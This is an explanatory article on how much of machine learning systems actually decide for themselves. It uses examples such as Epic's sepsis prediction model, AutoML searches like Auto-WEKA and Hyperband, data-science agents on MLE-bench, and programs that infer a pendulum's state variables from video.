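# Autonomy in machine learning: what systems can and cannot do on their own

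## What autonomy in learning means and what people still do

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which a program improves at a task by processing data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote for every case. It is used to build spam filters, speech recognisers and chatbots. The computer does the learning in the narrow sense that it adjusts the numbers inside the system. People do much of the rest, including deciding what the system should learn, from which data and for how long, and how to tell whether it worked. Autonomy here means the degree to which a system itself makes the decisions that its learning and acting require. A system can have a good deal of autonomy over one of these decisions and none over another.

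### How a learning system comes about

Machine learning starts with data, often a table in which each row is a case and each column is a variable (a quantity that can vary, such as a patient's temperature or a planet's speed). A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its adjustable numbers are called parameters. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. Training means changing the parameters to reduce the loss, and deployment means putting the trained model to use.

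*AutonoML* (Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys, 2020), a survey of attempts to automate this work, gives a minimal example. A data scientist picks the straight line y = ax + b as the model, starts it at a = 1 and b = 0, and imports pairs of known x and y values. The learning algorithm calculates the line with the smallest squared error and changes the parameters to, say, a = 2 and b = 5. The model then returns a y for any new x. A person chose the line, the squared error and the x, and the computer found the values of a and b. The split is similar for a large neural network, though it has billions of parameters and reaches their values in many small steps.

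Choosing a line matters because limited data always fit more than one explanation. Ten points that lie roughly on a line also fit countless wiggly curves exactly. Every learning method therefore has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some explanations over others. People also set hyperparameters, the values that stay fixed during training, such as the size of a network. They compare settings on validation data and judge the finished model on test data, which must contain none of the examples used to train it or choose its settings.

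People fix different things in advance depending on the type of learning. In supervised learning, every training input comes with the right answer, and the loss compares the model's answer with it. People choose the question and usually supply the answers. Self-supervised learning takes its answers from the data by hiding part of an example and training the model to fill it in. Language models begin their training this way, by predicting the next piece of a text. People don't have to label anything, but they still choose the texts, the prediction task and the size of the model.

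In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that measures how well it did. People write the formula or build the test that produces the reward, and they usually also choose the actions available to the system. Some designs add intrinsic motivation, which is reward the system generates for itself, such as when it encounters something new. The designer still decides what counts as new.

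Current products combine these methods. A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions, often with software tools, to achieve a goal.

### The decisions in one ordinary project

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which makes record-keeping software for hospitals, supplies a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. They tested the second version in the Mass General Brigham hospitals. That version uses a common type of supervised learning,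 in which each of many decision trees corrects errors left by the trees before it.

People still have to decide which inputs a model should use. Epic's developers chose 66 inputs for its sepsis alarm from 900 candidate variables, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Software may well have done much of the selection, but it needed a list of candidates to select from. The alarm's first version had used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model that relies on those orders may only reproduce the doctor's suspicion. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, list this among the possible causes of that version's poor performance. *Real-World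 Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* reports that the team behind a different sepsis system, at Duke University, deliberately included such inputs because its earlier work had shown that they helped. The right choice depends on the alarm's purpose, which is not in the data.

People also choose what the model should predict. Medicine has several working definitions of sepsis: Sepsis-3, common in research; SEP-1, which US hospitals use to report the quality of their care; and the Adult Sepsis Event, used in public health surveillance. Dutta and colleagues applied all three to the same 198,494 hospital encounters. Sepsis was present in 2.9% of encounters under Sepsis-3, 1.2% under SEP-1 and 2.0% under the Adult Sepsis Event. The model's measured performance also varied with the definition. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that the model scores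 a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUROC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, the definition the hospitals had used to train it, 0.94 for SEP-1 and 0.85 for the Adult Sepsis Event. On a measure that also reflects how many alarms are true, the model scored higher for Sepsis-3 than for SEP-1, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as septic.

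Even after settling the definition, people have to decide what counts as success. Tuttle and colleagues scored the model in two ways on the same 31,951 hospitalizations. Using the peak score from each hospitalization, they got an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. Scoring each hourly prediction, which is closer to how a nurse sees them, they got an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for every true one.

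The vendor, Epic, largely decided how long to train the model. It fixed the hyperparameters, which in models of this type normally include the number of trees or a rule for when to stop adding them. The Mass General Brigham team matched the inputs to their own records and trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023. Each health system also picks the score that triggers an alert. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 in one and 37 in another.

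Finally, someone must decide when to retrain. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) reduces this to an inequality. Retraining has a cost whether or not the world has changed, since it takes computing power and the new version may turn out worse at something. Leaving the model alone has a cost only if the world has changed. So the team should retrain when

P(the world has changed) > cost of retraining / cost of keeping a stale model.

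If retraining costs $10,000 and a stale model would lose $50,000, the threshold for retraining is a 20% probability that the model is stale. In practice, teams often pick a threshold that seems reasonable or that matches their existing schedule.

A project with ten decisions and three options for each has 3^10, or 59,049, possible versions, by the counting rule in *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026).

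The hospitals could choose from existing definitions, but the company studied in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) had to work out its own. It sold car dealers the details of people who needed a loan, and it wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was one that a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the staff turned to credit scores. The scores came in overlapping ranges, so they settled on whether a score exceeded 500. The models did slightly better than a coin flip on cases near that line, and the company halted the project. At each step, people talked the problem over and replaced the goal with something easier to measure.

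According to *Self-directed Machine Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Xie, 2022), human experts in conventional machine learning choose the tasks, data, models, optimization algorithms and evaluation metrics. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik similarly argue that the field leaves learning to human experts.

### Automation and autonomy

A system can run untouched for years and still have almost no autonomy. The first version of Epic's sepsis alarm had fixed coefficients. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts as COVID-19 arrived. From three weeks before a health system's first case to three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% while daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The remaining patients were sicker on average, and the study did not measure accuracy, so many of the extra alerts may have been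 correct. But the model could not detect that its circumstances had changed. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

An automated system runs a fixed procedure without people, while an autonomous one also revises the procedure as conditions change. Kedziora and colleagues make this distinction. They describe a system for automated machine learning (AutoML), which builds models with little human help, as a tool "turned off after use", and they define an autonomous system by "the capacity to persist and adapt". Scales of automation, like the one in *How Much Automation Does a Data Scientist Want?* (2021), measure how much people take part, so a fixed procedure could rank at the top of one without being autonomous.

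Sometimes the right answer to the same question changes, as when health authorities begin to count infections without symptoms. This is called concept drift, and one method in the survey, Paired Learners, lets a program revise its own procedure in response. It runs two models side by side, one trained on all the data since its start and the other only on a recent window. While the right answers stay the same, the first model should do at least as well as the second because it has more data. If the second becomes clearly better, the old data have probably become misleading, and the system replaces the first model with a fresh one.

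A person still chose the length of the window and the meaning of "clearly better", so the program revises the model by a rule that a person wrote. The distinction still holds, because a system with such a rule can respond to changes that its builders never listed, but autonomy then depends on how many layers of the procedure remain fixed. No rule of this type can act before the evidence arrives. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* concerns models that AutoML had built from the records of a German university hospital. Adjusting them to the pandemic was possible only in retrospect, because nobody could foresee at its start how far the data would shift.

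### Four abilities and how strong they are

To take over the decisions in the sepsis project, a system would need to do variable selection, either by picking variables from a given list or by constructing them from raw data. For a moving object, the best possible result is a set of state variables, a minimal set of quantities that determines how the object will move next. A pendulum's state variables are its angle and the speed at which the angle changes. The system would also need to generate goals and sub-goals, and to do resource control, which means deciding how much time, computation, memory or money to use, and on what. The part of resource control that involves reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop is called metareasoning.

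The remaining ability is explaining one's own decisions. An explanation is faithful if it matches the process that produced the decision. A plausible explanation can still be unfaithful. If an alarm reported "high fever" when an order for antibiotics had raised the score, a doctor might well accept the false explanation.

A system can have any of these abilities in a weak or a strong form. It may only pick from a list that someone supplied, as with the 900 candidate variables. It may construct new candidates, such as a ratio of two laboratory values. Zhu and colleagues, for example, hope for machines that choose an evaluation metric from a large set "or even develop new evaluation metrics". A system may also be able to judge whether any of the candidates serves the purpose, which is a different sort of task from producing them.

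*Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with fifteen data scientists, gives examples of such judgment. One interviewee tuned an essay scorer on the most prominent metric in the literature. The resulting model almost never gave the top mark of six, though some students would rewrite an essay 30 times or more to get one. Another interviewee had a model that predicted the results of coeliac disease tests with good accuracy, but then realised that the patients with test results had already looked ill to their doctors, whereas the clinic wanted to screen everyone who came in. No workaround seemed feasible, and the project ended.

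The accuracy figure did not reveal the fault in either case. Guerdan and colleagues also found that their interviewees set strict cut-offs for predictive performance (one wanted an AUROC of 0.7) but were flexible about validity, meaning whether the model measures what it should. They suspect this is because performance, unlike validity, can be reduced to a single number. If so, the lack of such a number also makes judgment hard to automate, because an optimization algorithm needs a number to improve.

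A top-level goal is the aim that people give a system or train it for, and it does not derive from another aim. A sub-goal is an intermediate aim that a system adopts because it helps to reach another goal. Zhu and colleagues propose a function that takes in the ultimate goal, a graph of known tasks, the machine's resources and its results so far, and returns a sequence of tasks. They compare this to a cook who splits making dinner into buying the ingredients, preparing them, cooking and seasoning. The dinner corresponds to the ultimate goal, which the function is given. A system may therefore be excellent at finding sub-goals without choosing its top-level goal, and few people would want a system such as a hospital alarm to choose its own purpose.

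### Why this bears on trust

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. It grades autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A developer can make a very capable agent wait for approval at every step, or let a mediocre one run while the user only watches. General capability therefore does not determine how much supervision an agent needs. People can safely stop supervising a particular decision only if the system makes it well, or can detect when it does not and hand the decision back.

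Epic's sepsis alarm fails on both counts in the first hour of a hospital visit. Until a blood count is available, the second version's scores vary so much that Epic advises hospitals to discard them. At the University of Michigan, one of the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, 30% of sepsis cases began before a blood count was available. These early scores look like any others, numbers from 0 to 100, and people wrote the rule to discard them after looking at how the model performed.

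## Automated machine learning on a table of data

Much of the work in the sepsis project was trying a model, checking its score, changing something and trying again. Automated machine learning (AutoML) software runs this loop itself. The user supplies a table, names the column to predict, picks a measure of success and sets a time limit, and the software returns a trained model. *Taking the Human out of Learning Applications* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) includes a limited computing budget in its definition of AutoML and leaves problem definition, data collection and deployment to people.

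### One search over algorithms and settings

Choosing a learning algorithm and choosing its settings used to be separate jobs. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, merged them by treating the algorithm as one more setting. Their tool covers all 39 classification algorithms in WEKA, a free software package, along with its methods for selecting columns. It looks for the algorithm A and settings λ that minimise

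(1/k) × [L₁(A, λ) + L₂(A, λ) + … + Lₖ(A, λ)].

This is the cross-validated loss. The tool splits the rows into k equal parts, called folds. It trains a model on every fold except the first and measures the loss on the first fold, which gives L₁. It then does the same for the second fold to get L₂, and so on, so every row is used for testing once. With 1,000 rows and ten folds, each model trains on 900 rows and predicts the other 100.

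There are too many combinations to try them all, so Auto-WEKA uses Bayesian optimization. It fits a second model that predicts the loss from the settings, tries the combination with the highest expected improvement, and refits the model with the new result included. Suppose the lowest error so far is 10%, and the second model gives a new combination equal chances of 8% and 14%. Its average error would be 11%, which is worse. But a 14% result would only use up one trial, so it counts as zero improvement. The expected improvement is therefore half of 2 points, or 1 point, and the combination may be worth trying. The loop stops when the user's time budget runs out, and it can only return an algorithm from the list that people gave it.

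### Choosing and building columns

The simplest way to choose columns is a filter, which scores each column separately, for example by its correlation with the answer, and keeps the best. Filters are fast but can miss columns that matter only in combination. If patients fall ill exactly when two yes-or-no columns differ, each column alone may show no correlation with illness. A wrapper trains the actual model on different sets of columns and compares the results. This can find such pairs, but 20 columns have more than a million subsets, so most wrappers add or drop one column at a time. A wrapper that only adds columns may still miss the pair.

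A penalty method makes the selection part of training. The best known is the lasso, which fits a linear model with coefficients b₁ to bₚ by minimising

squared error + λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + … + |bₚ|).

The lasso keeps a column only if it reduces the error by more than its coefficient adds to the penalty. When the columns are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. If that amount is 0.5, coefficients of 2.0, −0.8 and 0.3 become 1.5, −0.3 and 0, and the third column drops out. The software can choose λ, the weight on the penalty, by cross-validation.

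AutoML tools also build new columns. OpenFE, for instance, applies a fixed list of operations to the existing columns and discards the results that don't help. Volkova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026) present TabDAG, a system in which a language model proposes new columns as small pieces of code. They note that a ratio of two columns, or an average outcome per group, can improve predictions more than a change of model. But group averages can leak the outcome the model is meant to predict. If a patient's own outcome goes into the average for their postcode, the model scores well in cross-validation and fails in use. TabDAG checks for this by changing the recorded outcome in one row at a time and confirming that the row's new columns stay the same.

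### How noise passes for signal

Choosing columns can also leak the answer. Take a table with 100 rows, half labelled yes and half no, and 1,000 columns of random numbers unrelated to the label. A 5% significance test passes 5% of unrelated columns on average, so about 50 pass. With 100 rows, a column passes if its correlation with the label is above about 0.2 or below about -0.2, and the columns that pass have an average absolute correlation of about 0.23.

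We can now cross-validate a simple model that adds up the 50 columns, after reversing the sign of those with a negative correlation. In each row, each column is shifted towards the right answer by 0.23 units on average, with random variation of about 1 unit. The 50 columns together give an apparent signal of 50 × 0.23 = 11.5 units. Their combined random variation is only about 7.1 units, because it grows with the square root of the number of columns. With a signal 1.6 times as large as the noise, the model gets about 95% of the rows right in cross-validation, but it would be right only half the time on new data.

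Each fold's model was trained without the held-out rows, but those rows had already helped to choose the columns. The solution is to choose the columns again within each fold, using only the training rows. For each fold, the software tests all 1,000 columns on 90 rows, keeps the 50 or so that pass, trains the model and scores it on the other ten rows. Accuracy then averages about 50%, which is correct. The formula above describes this procedure if the algorithm A includes the column selection, because A then uses only the training folds.

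A milder form of the problem remains, since part of the winner's score in a long search is due to luck. Thornton and colleagues found larger gains in cross-validation than on test data. In the TabDAG searches, an average of about 39 candidates scored within one standard deviation of the winner, and stopping halfway would have produced a different winner in 17 of 30 cases.

### Dividing a budget

Most candidates in a search are poor, and training all of them fully wastes money. Successive halving, which Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, describe and extend, gives many candidates a little training, drops the worst and spends more on the rest. The original version keeps half in each round. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) sets out a version that keeps the best third and triples their budget:

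| Round | Candidates | Units for each | Cost of round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units. Training all 81 candidates for 81 units each would take 6,561, about 16 times as much. If the software can resume training where it left off, the total falls from 405 to 297.

The method predicts later results from early ones, so it may drop a candidate that learns slowly but would have finished first. A user could instead spend the same 405 units training five candidates fully, and it is hard to know beforehand which plan is better. Hyperband tries both, along with three plans in between that start with 34, 15 and 8 candidates. The user no longer has to choose the number of candidates but still sets the maximum number of units for each candidate and the fraction to drop. The user also decides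 when to stop, because Li and colleagues recommend repeating the procedure indefinitely and Hyperband does not estimate whether another hour of search would be worthwhile.

### A good predictor that would mislead a hospital

In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes the project. The most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. But a different model, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death.

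The pattern was real because patients with asthma who caught pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers could have deleted this rule, but they could not see what similar patterns the neural network had learned, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients. The 2015 paper presents a more accurate type of model that graphs the effect of each variable, so that doctors can find such patterns and correct them.

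A variable can predict well and still mislead a decision. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose 11% of all pneumonia patients die, while among those with asthma, 5% die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. If everyone with asthma gets intensive care, the table shows only the 5% death rate for them. That rate is right for predicting deaths under current practice, but deciding whom to send home requires the 25% rate, which can't be estimated from the table because it includes no patients with asthma who went without intensive care.

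Cross-validation cannot reveal the mistake, because the held-out patients received the same care. Adding a column for intensive care would not help either, because it would have the same value for every patient with asthma. The table could look the same if asthma actually protected people from pneumonia. To tell the two situations apart, someone has to know how the hospital treats asthma or run an experiment.

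### What column names add

Conventional AutoML works the same way if someone renames every column x1, x2 and so on. A language model can use the names, because its training texts contain a great deal about asthma, loans and house prices. How much this helps depends on how much data the model has to learn from.

Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompts to Trees*, asked four language models to classify cases without any examples to learn from. When they hid the names of the columns and classes, accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, by 20 percentage points on average. On a data set about brain tumours, one model's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%, below the 50% expected from guessing at random between the two classes. A large drop is expected, since a model with no names and no examples cannot tell which numbers matter or which class is which. Names can matter far less when a model has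 data to train on. In *Tabular Incremental Inference* (2026), replacing them with random strings reduced one trained model's performance by only about 2% on each of two data sets.

False names may mislead a model, so a gap in scores between true and false names does not prove that the true ones help. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) makes this point and adds a comparison with neutral names. Volkova and colleagues tested true, false and neutral names on two data sets, one on noise from aircraft wing sections and one from particle physics. The scores below are for test data, and R² is the share of the variation that the model explains.

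| Columns available to the model | Wing noise (R²) | Particle physics (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Original columns only | 0.948 | 0.805 |
| New columns, neutral labels | 0.966 | 0.808 |
| New columns, shuffled names | 0.967 | 0.807 |
| New columns, true names | 0.975 | 0.814 |

True names gave the best result on both, though about two thirds of the gain on wing noise came without them. The wing-noise search was also faster with true names, needing about eight attempts to reach a level that took the others 45 to 50. Volkova and colleagues ran only one search per condition, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

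The language model proposed some useful columns, but any single proposal was unreliable. Volkova and colleagues asked it 16 times for new columns without giving it any scores. The best proposal achieved 79% of the full search's gain on the median data set, but an average proposal made predictions worse on five of the ten data sets. Using names also did not give the language model a clear lead over older methods. TabDAG beat the original columns in 19 of 30 tests, and OpenFE, which does not use names, did so in 18. The differences in rank between the methods were not statistically significant.

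TabDAG also gives a reason for each new column. For a data set called "house", whose column meanings the researchers withheld, the winning program sorted the rows into eight clusters, with the sensible-sounding note "Groups regions by socio-economic attributes". With one standard type of model, the program scored an R² of 0.670 on test data, slightly below the 0.673 for the original columns. The system tests its code for errors and leaks but doesn't check whether its reasons are true.

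All of these experiments measure prediction on more rows from the same source, and none tests whether a language model would recognise a case like the asthma rule.

### Agents that do the whole project

A data-science agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises its work. It isn't limited to a list of algorithms. The usual test is MLE-bench, which according to *Praxist* (2026) consists of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle, involving tables, images, text, time series and signals. An agent earns a medal if its score would have won one against the human competitors. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports medals in 70.7% of the competitions with 24 hours for each and 76.0% with 48 hours.

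Their agent keeps a list of problems that may be holding back its score, with possible solutions and a confidence in each. It ranks the next experiment by

confidence / (earlier attempts at the same problem + 1).

A solution with confidence 0.8 to a problem the agent has already attacked three times scores 0.2, which ranks it below an untried idea with confidence 0.3. The agent changes one thing at a time, keeps the change if it brings the predicted gain, and undoes it otherwise. It adjusts its confidence in either case. The agent has more control over its resources than Hyperband does because it decides what each experiment is for, although people still set the time limit of 24 or 48 hours.

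Medal rates are a coarse measure. *MLE-World* (2026) uses 17 of these competitions, and in nine of them no submission earned a medal, so the medal rate would not show any progress there.

Agents have less of an advantage on ordinary tables. In *Agentic Search Spaces for Tabular Machine Learning*, Sergazinov, Chistyakov and colleagues (2026) let an agent edit a model freely on four data sets, with 50 attempts on each. The agent finished 0.1% behind a conventional search and cost $20 to $50 per data set. They attribute this result to the agent returning to a few familiar techniques and tuning numerical settings inefficiently. They then had the agent write alternative parts for the model and used conventional search to choose among them, which came out 1.3% ahead. For this second method, people divided the model into parts, capped the number of alternatives and set the number of trials.

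A system can also skip the search. TabPFN is a neural network that its developers train in advance, and it can make predictions from a new table without tuning. According to the developers' report, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), it has an Elo rating of 1866 on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. AutoGluon 1.6, a leading AutoML tool, has a rating of 1786 with a four-hour limit. An 80-point lead means winning about 61% of comparisons, though the margins of error overlap.

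Agents look weaker when important information lies outside the main table. In *AgentDS Technical Report*, Luo, Du and colleagues (2026) built 17 business problems from artificial data and put some of the useful signals in images, documents and other files. Three agents would have placed 9th, 10th and 11th among 29 human teams who were free to use AI. Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise remains essential, but the agents had ten minutes per problem while the teams had ten days, and the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic has since surpassed. In *TML-bench*, Pinchuk (2026) gave ten open models 4, 10 and 20 minutes on four Kaggle tasks and found that average performance improved with more time.

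*AgenticDataBench* (2026) is more directly relevant to variable selection. It grades agents on separate skills in 15 fields. In loan modelling, one of the agents' weakest skills was testing which columns are related to the outcome, on which they scored an average of 0.34.

### Seven levels of automation

*A Level-wise Taxonomic Perspective on Automated Machine Learning to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker Santu, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) ranks tools by how many of a data scientist's tasks they automate.

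| Level | What the software does | Examples in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people program the learning algorithm themselves | Python, Java |
| 1 | Runs a basic learning algorithm | Simple decision-tree programs |
| 2 | Also helps to compare and test models, as a separate step | scikit-learn, WEKA |
| 3 | Trains, compares and tests models in one process | Auto-WEKA, DataRobot |
| 4 | Also constructs columns | ML Bazaar, RapidMiner |
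| 5 | Also turns a prediction goal into labelled examples | ComposeML with a level 4 tool |
| 6 | Also formulates the task and recommends what to do with the results | None |

The work at levels 5 and 6 includes choices such as which definition of sepsis to use, or whether to predict credit scores instead of the quality of car-loan leads. Karmaker Santu and colleagues give a similar example, in which an app maker predicts the number of sessions per week because enjoyment is hard to measure.

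Conventional AutoML tools are still at levels 3 and 4. An agent that wins a medal on MLE-bench is also working at level 4, because the competition's organisers have already supplied the question, the labels and the measure of success. The same agent will define labels or suggest a question if someone asks it to. The taxonomy's levels depend only on whether a tool automates a task, so such an agent could qualify for level 5 or even 6. A Kaggle medal doesn't show whether the agent would do those higher-level tasks well.

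## Finding the variables behind physical motion

AutoML tools start from columns of data that somebody has already named and measured, but a video of a swinging pendulum contains only pixel values. Even a small colour frame, 128 pixels wide and 128 high, has 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 of them, and none is the arm's angle or speed, the pendulum's two state variables.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, built a program that tries to find state variables from video alone. They used videos of nine systems, including several pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire, and did not specify what the program should measure.

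### From pixels to a few numbers

The program first learns to predict the video. It takes in two consecutive frames because a single frame shows where the pendulum is but not which way it is moving. An autoencoder, a neural network with a narrow middle, compresses the two frames into a shorter list of numbers and then expands the list into a prediction of the next two frames. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted and real pixels. If the predictions are good, the list must contain all the information from the first two frames that is needed to predict the next two.

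The list is still far too long, with 64 numbers in one version and 8,192 in another. Chen and colleagues found that narrowing the middle of the network made its predictions deteriorate long before the list was as short as it could be, so they estimate the right length separately. Each pair of frames gives one list, and each list is a point in a space with 64 or 8,192 dimensions. For a pendulum, the points lie on a curved surface within that space, because only two things about the pendulum vary. The dimension of this surface, called the system's intrinsic dimension, equals the number of state variables.

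Counting neighbours gives the dimension. On a line, a point has twice as many neighbours within twice the distance. On a surface it has four times as many, and in d dimensions 2^d times as many. The Levina-Bickel estimator uses the distances from a point to its k nearest neighbours, from T₁ for the nearest to Tₖ for the farthest:

d = (k − 2) / [log(Tₖ/T₁) + log(Tₖ/T₂) + … + log(Tₖ/Tₖ₋₁)],

with natural logarithms. Take five neighbours. If their number grows in step with distance, as on a line, typical distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The logarithms add up to 3.26, so d is 3/3.26, or about 0.9. On a surface, the number of neighbours grows with the square of the distance, so typical distances are the square roots of 1 to 5. The logarithms then add up to 1.63, and d is about 1.8. With more neighbours, the two results come closer to 1 and 2. The program averages the estimate over all the points.

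A second autoencoder then compresses the long list to exactly that many numbers. Chen and colleagues call these numbers neural state variables.

The early results looked good. Columbia Engineering (2022), the team's school, reports that the program estimated 2.05 state variables for a single pendulum and 4.7 for a double pendulum, in which a second arm hangs from the end of the first. A double pendulum has four. Zhang, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Aligning AI-driven Discovery with Human Intuition*, later reran the method and compared it with their own version, which is biased toward variables that change smoothly over time.

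| System | True number | First results | Rerun | Smooth version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 4.7 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic double pendulum | 6 | 6 (rounded) | 4.46 | 6.00 |
| Air dancer (an inflatable advertising figure) | Unknown | 8 | 4.29 | 3.60 |
| Lava lamp | Unknown | 8 | 5.05 | 4.99 |
| Flames | Unknown | 24 | 10.39 | 8.01 |

The method would be most useful for systems that nobody has worked out. The rerun's numbers for those systems were roughly half the original ones, and there is no known true value to compare them against to judge which are better.

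Even the good results relied on some human knowledge. Chen and colleagues rounded each estimate to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs, a rule from mechanics that the program did not discover. The same rounding would have excluded the correct answer for a fluid flowing past a cylinder. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (Huang, Cho and Chen, 2024) found that three variables describe this flow, which agrees with earlier mathematical analysis.

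Interpreting the variables was harder. Two of the four variables for the double pendulum corresponded loosely to the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with speeds, energies and various combinations, but nothing matched well. Kramer notes in *Learning state variables for physical systems* that the variables have no units and that an expert still has to say what they mean. The variables did contain physical information, since a small extra network trained on labelled examples could calculate a single pendulum's angle from its two neural state variables with an error of about 6 degrees.

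### Why the same motion has many descriptions

Each time the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. This is expected because a set of state variables is never unique. Let s be the state of a system, g(s) its next state and f(s) the picture that the camera records. Suppose we replace s with u = h(s), where h is any function with an inverse h⁻¹. For a pendulum, u might be the sum and the difference of the angle and its speed. The next value of u is h(g(h⁻¹(u))), and the picture is f(h⁻¹(u)). Every frame stays the same, so video can't show whether s or u is the right description.

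Chen and colleagues suggest kinetic and potential energy as another pair of variables for the pendulum. Strictly, that pair is incomplete, because the energies don't show which side the arm is on or which way it is swinging.

One might hope that statistics would single out the natural variables, for instance by requiring them to be independent of each other. A simple case shows why this is not enough. Let X and Y be independent variables that both follow the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotate them by 45 degrees:

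U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (X − Y)/√2.

U and V also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. A plot of many (X, Y) pairs is a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation. Someone who only observes data generated from the pair therefore cannot tell whether X and Y or U and V are the underlying variables.

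Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that this problem is general. Their theorem concerns disentanglement, which means finding a representation in which each number corresponds to one underlying factor. If two or more independent factors generate the data, infinitely many reversible functions can mix them so that each new variable depends on every old one, while the joint distribution stays unchanged. Unsupervised learning uses only unlabelled data, so it cannot distinguish the original factors from the mixtures. A method that finds the original factors must rely on its inductive bias or on extra information. The theorem covers unordered examples, whereas video frames are ordered in time, but the argument with h shows that this order does not remove the ambiguity without assumptions about the variables or their laws.

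Interventions can supply the extra information. Suppose an experimenter sets X to 3 and leaves Y alone. This changes only one of X and Y, but it changes both U and V, since each now averages 3/√2, or about 2.1. If we know that the experimenter changed only one variable, X and Y are the better description.

Data from several environments can help in a similar way. In a second laboratory, X might vary twice as widely, so its variance is 4 instead of 1. X and Y are still independent, but U and V now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a variance of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 each, which makes their correlation 0.6. A learner that looks for variables independent in both laboratories will reject U and V. It has to assume that the true variables remain independent and produce the data in the same way in both places. When the data depend on the variables in a more complicated way than a rotation, it needs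 more environments and further assumptions.

A program that only watches videos cannot intervene, so Zhang and colleagues instead biased the program toward variables that change smoothly. They penalised changes in the variables from frame to frame, changes in those changes, and so on to the fourth order. The original program's variables often jumped between frames, while the new ones moved gradually, as angles do. A formula search could also express the new variables in terms of the angle and its speed. For the single pendulum, the best formula had a mean squared error of 0.006, compared with 0.34 for the original method. Even so, the formula for the first variable combined three sines of the angle, so the program had not found the angle itself. For the double pendulum, the new variables shared hardly more information with the standard physical variables than the old ones did (1.39 against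 1.35, a difference within the margin of error).

Variables can be useful even if they aren't the ones in textbooks. Huang and colleagues also required the variables to change smoothly. The program could satisfy this rule by squeezing all the motion into a tiny range of values, so they added a second rule that spread the values out. They then trained a network to calculate how fast each variable changes in any given state. A system can stay at rest in the states where all these rates are zero, and a pendulum's behaviour close to such a state gives its natural frequency. The researchers regard the results as a starting point that people still have to verify.

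### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

A network can predict motion well without using the variables physicists would use. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses with the sun at one focus, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that depends on mass and distance and that also governs falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained only to predict positions learns anything like Newton's theory.

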